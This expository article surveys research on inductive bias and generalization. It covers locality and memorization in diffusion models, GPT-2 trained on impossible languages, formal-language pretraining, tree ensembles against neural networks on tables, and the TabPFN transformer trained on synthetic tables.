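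This is unusually direct evidence for the architecture explanation, since the formula predicts individual images rather than an average score. But Kamb and Ganguli set the formula's patch size by measuring how large a neighborhood the trained networks used at each stage, not by predicting it from the architecture. Their U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks the image in steps and then enlarges it again) could use the whole image, so its layout alone can't explain why it used small patches.

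The formula also did less well on a U-Net with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. It explained about 77% of the variation there, compared with 48% for a formula that only copies. The network often made a recognizable object where the formula made a jumble of patches.

### Does locality come from the network or the photos?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the small neighborhoods come from the photos. The paper reports similar neighborhoods in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolution.

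Two pixels are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and we want to estimate the first from noisy versions of both. The best linear estimate multiplies the two noisy values by these weights:

| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
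| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In photos, neighboring pixels are usually more similar in color than distant ones, so a good denoiser relies mainly on neighbors. It also relies on them less as the noise falls, which fits the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli measured. Lukoianov and colleagues found very different neighborhoods on specialized sets of images with different correlations. They conclude that the architecture mainly serves to capture patterns of locality already in the data.

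If the data explained everything, changing the network would make little difference. Levine and Weiss (2026) tested this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 photos from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, then generated images from each network using the same starting noise.

| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers (which shrink the image) | New and fairly realistic faces |
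| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training photos |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (numbers stored for each location) | Blurred faces |
| Edges of the image wrap around | Images that ignore where features belong on a face |

All five networks had the same data, so the architecture matters. Locality doesn't fully explain the results, because the standard network and the last two in the table use equally large neighborhoods but produce different images. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture's inductive bias fits the images it has to produce.

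They also worked out what some very simple denoisers generate. A linear denoiser depends only on the average and correlations of its training data. If the data forms three separate clusters, the denoiser therefore fills in the space between them and generates a single cloud, however much data it is trained on.

The experiment with U-Nets has two weaknesses. The comparison is mostly visual, and 1,000 photos is a very small training set. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) describes an earlier finding that diffusion models produce nearly identical images even when their architectures and optimizers differ. The two results are compatible if architecture matters most when training images are scarce, as it did in comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks.

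A transformer can also learn to use small neighborhoods. An, Wang and colleagues trained transformers to remove noise from images (*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, 2024). With 10 training images, the attention layers used much the same parts of the image for every output position, but with 100,000, each position relied mainly on its neighbors.

The researchers then built this preference in by restricting the first six of the network's twelve attention layers to small windows. This reduced the gap between its performance on training images and on new ones, across six image datasets and two network sizes. It also improved the quality of the generated images when there were 10,000 training images, but with 100,000 the quality was about the same or slightly worse. The network could learn the preference from enough images, and building it in helped mainly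 when there were too few.

### Two networks with no photos in common

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) split a collection of face photos into two sets with no photos in common, trained a U-Net on each, and generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. With up to 100 photos per set, each network copied photos from its own set. With 1,000, the images were distorted versions of training photos. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't closely resemble any photo in either set.

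This supports the data view, since with enough photos it no longer matters which ones the network learned from. But 100,000 is tiny compared with the number of possible 80-by-80-pixel images, which would be 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ even if each pixel could only be black or white. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that the networks can learn from so few photos only because they have strong inductive biases that suit faces.

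They looked for those biases in the way a network removes noise. For any one noisy image, its calculation amounts to splitting the image into patterns and multiplying each pattern by a factor, usually between 0 and 1. If a pattern has strength c in the clean image and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best factor is

c² / (c² + σ²)

With σ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 is multiplied by 0.9, and a pattern of strength 0.3 by 0.08. The method works well if a few strong patterns make up most of the image, because it can then remove nearly everything else as noise. In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that ran along the outlines of objects and across smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns *geometry-adaptive harmonic bases*.

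The researchers then trained networks on other kinds of images to find out whether the waves came from the faces or from the networks:

- *Smooth regions with smooth outlines.* Mathematicians already knew that wave patterns of this kind are nearly the best choice here. The networks used them, and their error fell at nearly the best possible rate as the noise decreased.
- *Disks.* Each image showed one disk, which varied only in its position (two numbers), its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns, one for each of these numbers. The networks found those five but also kept some unnecessary waves, which let noise through.
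- *Shuffled faces.* The researchers moved the pixels of every face in the same way, so that neighboring pixels no longer belonged together. The networks did much worse than on ordinary faces.

The disks are the best evidence that the preference comes from the network, because the waves appeared even though the data didn't require them. The shuffled faces test the match between network and task, because shuffling keeps all the information in the images but makes them unsuited to a convolutional network.

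Waves can't be the general explanation, though. An and colleagues found no such patterns in their transformers, yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images these generalized better than U-Nets that needed the same amount of computation. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) also found the waves in U-Nets but not in transformers. Kadkhodaie and colleagues have no formal definition of the whole family of wave patterns, which makes it harder to predict which images a new network will handle well.

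### Stopping before the copies appear

A network that can copy its training photos may not train for long enough to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a U-Net with four million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 grayscale face photos, each 32 pixels square. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photo was less than about a third of its distance to the second nearest.

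The network produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photos. It began copying training photos after about 300 steps per photo, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 photos and 10 million for 32,768. Stopping between these two times gives good new images from a network that would eventually have copied its training photos. By the same arithmetic, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photos would begin copying before its images became good.

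Larger sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when the researchers used every photo at every step. In that setup, each network had used each of its photos equally often after the same number of steps, so less frequent training on each photo can't explain the delay.

Their explanation is that gradient descent learns smooth functions first. The perfect denoiser has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large set of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on exactly which photos are in the training set. Bonnaire and colleagues proved that a simplified network learns the two parts at separate times. Only the second layer of this network is trained, while the first keeps its random weights, so they could calculate the speed of learning exactly. In this network, the time needed to learn the jagged part grows in proportion to the number of examples.

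The training procedure therefore has a large effect even when the network and the photos stay the same. Architecture also affects the timing, since doubling the width of the U-Net halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before it began copying photos. If there are enough photos for the size of the network, it can't store them all and never copies them, however long it trains.

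Marion and Wu trained only U-Nets, with between 3 million and 201 million weights, on between 2,048 and 16,384 photos from CIFAR-10. They used four batch sizes and four learning rates. They measured quality by the distance between the generated images as a collection and a collection of real ones.

| Change | When copying starts | Best quality before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More photos | Later, in proportion | Better |
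| More weights | Earlier | Better |
| Smaller batches | After more steps, but about the same number of photos processed | Better |
| Higher learning rate | Later, after adjusting for the larger steps | Better |

In this experiment, a larger network trained on the same photos began copying them sooner, but it produced better images before that. If generalization depended only on having many photos per weight, the larger network would have done worse. Smaller batches and larger optimizer steps also each improved the images before copying began. Existing theories about flat regions mostly describe where training ends, so they don't directly explain these earlier improvements.

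Midway through training, the generated images became less like real photos for a while and then improved again, although the training error was low. The researchers can't explain this, and they didn't find it in similar experiments on ImageNet. They also found that the usual measures of image quality barely distinguish a network that makes new faces or animals from one that copies its training photos. These measures compare whole collections of images, and copied training photos, taken together, look much like test photos.

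Marion and Wu think early stopping largely explains why large diffusion models don't copy their training images, since nobody trains on millions of photos for long enough to cause copying. They consider what the network learns before that point a more important question, but leave it open. The patch and wave explanations are attempts to answer it. Marion and Wu's experiment can't show whether architecture or training matters more, because they left out other architectures, saying that a controlled comparison is difficult.

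### Languages that no people would speak

A similar dispute about language began when Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) that language models can't distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones, and so have no useful bias at all. Chomsky has long held that children are born knowing what a grammar can be like. Real grammars work with phrases rather than by counting words, so no language negates a sentence by always adding a word after the third one. People find such rules unnatural, but on Chomsky's view a language model learns them as easily as real ones. If so, its success with English isn't evidence of how people learn.

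Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by altering about 100 million words of English in different ways. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions and reversed all or part of each sentence in others. A subtler change replaced the "s" in verbs such as "walks" with a marker, placed either directly after the verb ("she walk S the dog in the park") or four words later ("she walk the dog in the S park"). The researchers trained new copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each version and measured how well the copies predicted the text.

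GPT-2 did best on ordinary English and worst on randomly shuffled sentences, with most other versions of English in between. GPT-2 also learned the marker better when it was next to the verb. Kallini and colleagues took this as evidence against Chomsky's claim.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Six different words can appear in 720 orders, so choosing an order at random adds as much as 9.5 bits of information that no learner could predict. A model can therefore have a higher error on such text without being biased against it. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) also criticizes the result, because GPT-2 had the most trouble with random shuffles but easily learned several other impossible languages, including some with fixed shuffles that no child could plausibly learn. The paper adds that language models need many orders of magnitude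 more text than children do.

The experiment with the marker avoids this problem, because both versions follow a fixed rule. But Hunter (2025) objects that it doesn't compare a rule about counting with a rule about phrases. Putting the marker directly after the verb requires no knowledge of phrases, and it may be easier to learn just because the two are close together. A fairer test would compare two rules that work over similar distances, only one of which depends on phrases.

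Later experiments gave mixed results:

- Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on its impossible versions, but some impossible languages were easier than some real ones.
- Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tried word orders that are rare or absent in human languages. The models often learned these more slowly but ended up about as good by some measures.
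- Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version just as easily, and they found no systematic separation between possible and impossible languages.

These results suggest that GPT-2 has a bias toward some properties of human language, probably including a preference for nearby words, but that this bias is much weaker than the one Chomsky attributes to children. They give little evidence about where the bias comes from. Kallini and colleagues trained only GPT-2 and altered only English, and they list both as limitations. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require training several architectures on the same languages with several optimizers.

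### Brackets before English

Another way to test the importance of bias is to train a new bias into a model. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs on music, computer code or strings of matching brackets. They then froze everything in each network except its vocabulary, which it relearned for Spanish, and tested it on Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random sequences. Brackets contain no Spanish words or facts, so the networks trained on them must have carried over something more general, such as keeping track of which symbols belong together.

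In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and let the whole network keep learning. They trained each transformer briefly on a *formal language*, a set of strings defined by exact rules, and then on ordinary text. One language required brackets to close in the reverse of the order they opened, as in ( [ ] ). The most useful language let different kinds of bracket cross, as in ( [ ) ].

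For a model with a billion parameters and about 1.6 billion tokens of text, this preparation cut the total number of tokens needed to reach the same error by 33%. The model also did better on tests of grammar. Per training step, the brackets reduced the error more than extra natural text did.

A simple version of the data view has trouble with this, because the brackets tell the model nothing about English. The result also shows that the starting point matters: two networks with the same architecture, optimizer and English text end up different because one began with better weights. But it doesn't show that a bias has to be in the architecture. The weights acquired it by training on examples. (It's also unclear how much of the advantage would remain after trillions of tokens, which is closer to what commercial models use.)

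### Why trees do well on tables

In a table of patients or loans, each column has its own meaning, and there may be no equivalent of neighboring pixels in an image. Rudin argues that deep networks often have no advantage on such data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared several networks with *tree ensembles*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The comparison covered 45 datasets, with up to about 10,000 training rows each, and hundreds of settings for each type of model. The tree ensembles were more accurate on average and much faster to train.

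To find out why, the researchers changed the data in ways that should affect one type of model more than the other. They first smoothed out sharp changes in the training answers. This made the trees much worse but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks were already failing to fit those changes. The researchers then added columns of useless numbers, which harmed plain networks more than trees because a tree can avoid using those columns.

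The most revealing test was to mix the columns together. Suppose a table has columns for income and age, and the right rule is "income above 50". We can replace the columns with

u = 0.8·income + 0.6·age

v = −0.6·income + 0.8·age

This rotation removes no information, since income can still be recovered as 0.8u − 0.6v. A plain network can undo it in its first layer. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it now needs many splits on u and v to approximate one slanted line. After rotations like this, the *networks* were more accurate than the trees.

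Rotating a table, like shuffling the pixels of faces, changes which model suits the data without changing the information in it. The trees' advantage depended on people having recorded income and age in separate columns. More data might reduce that advantage, but the experiment covered only moderate-sized tables, so we can't use it to estimate how many rows a network would need to catch up.

### A network trained on made-up tables

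In 2022, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues gave a network a better bias for tables without designing it like a tree. They trained a transformer, TabPFN, on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as input, along with new rows that lack an answer, and fills in the missing answers in one pass without adjusting its weights.

To make such a table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, a little like Wentworth's sprinkler diagram but with no names. It chooses a random function for each arrow, generates rows of numbers from the diagram, and picks one column as the answer. The designers made simple diagrams more common than complicated ones. Training then rewards the network for predicting hidden answers across all these tables, and the best possible prediction is

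P(answer | table) = Σ P(rule | table) · P(answer | rule)

Here the sum covers every rule the program could have used, weighting each one in proportion to how common it is and how well it fits the table.

In the staircase light example, suppose the program makes three staircase tables for every doorbell table. A network trained on these tables receives the three familiar cases, which fit both rules, and has to predict the light when both switches are up. Its best prediction is a 3/4 probability that the light is off. If the designers reverse the proportions, the best prediction is a 3/4 probability that the light is on. The designers can therefore choose the network's inductive bias by changing the data, without changing the architecture or the optimizer.

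The first TabPFN handled only about 1,000 rows. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues described a version for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods, including tree ensembles, did after four hours of tuning. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a maintained benchmark that compares all kinds of methods on 51 datasets. It found that models like TabPFN do best on small tables, and that tree ensembles are still strong, though other deep networks have caught up with them when given enough time and averaged together.

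Later in 2025, Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5 for tables with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and reported that it beat tuned tree ensembles on TabArena. The 2022 result therefore no longer holds for every network on small and medium tables. These comparisons don't cover tables with millions of rows.

It is debatable whether TabPFN supports the data view. Its bias came from an enormous amount of data, so a good bias doesn't have to be part of a network's layout. But Halevy and colleagues meant data collected from the world, and synthetic tables contain no observations of real patients or loans. Everything the network can learn from them about real tables comes from the program that generated them, which people wrote to express what they believed real tables are like. In Sutton's terms, researchers built in human knowledge, though of a very general kind.

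TabPFN's architecture still helps it generalize. The 2025 version processes rows and columns separately, and the order of the training rows doesn't affect its answer, which suits tables because their rows usually have no meaningful order. The counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues implies that the network also needed some built-in bias to learn from the synthetic tables.
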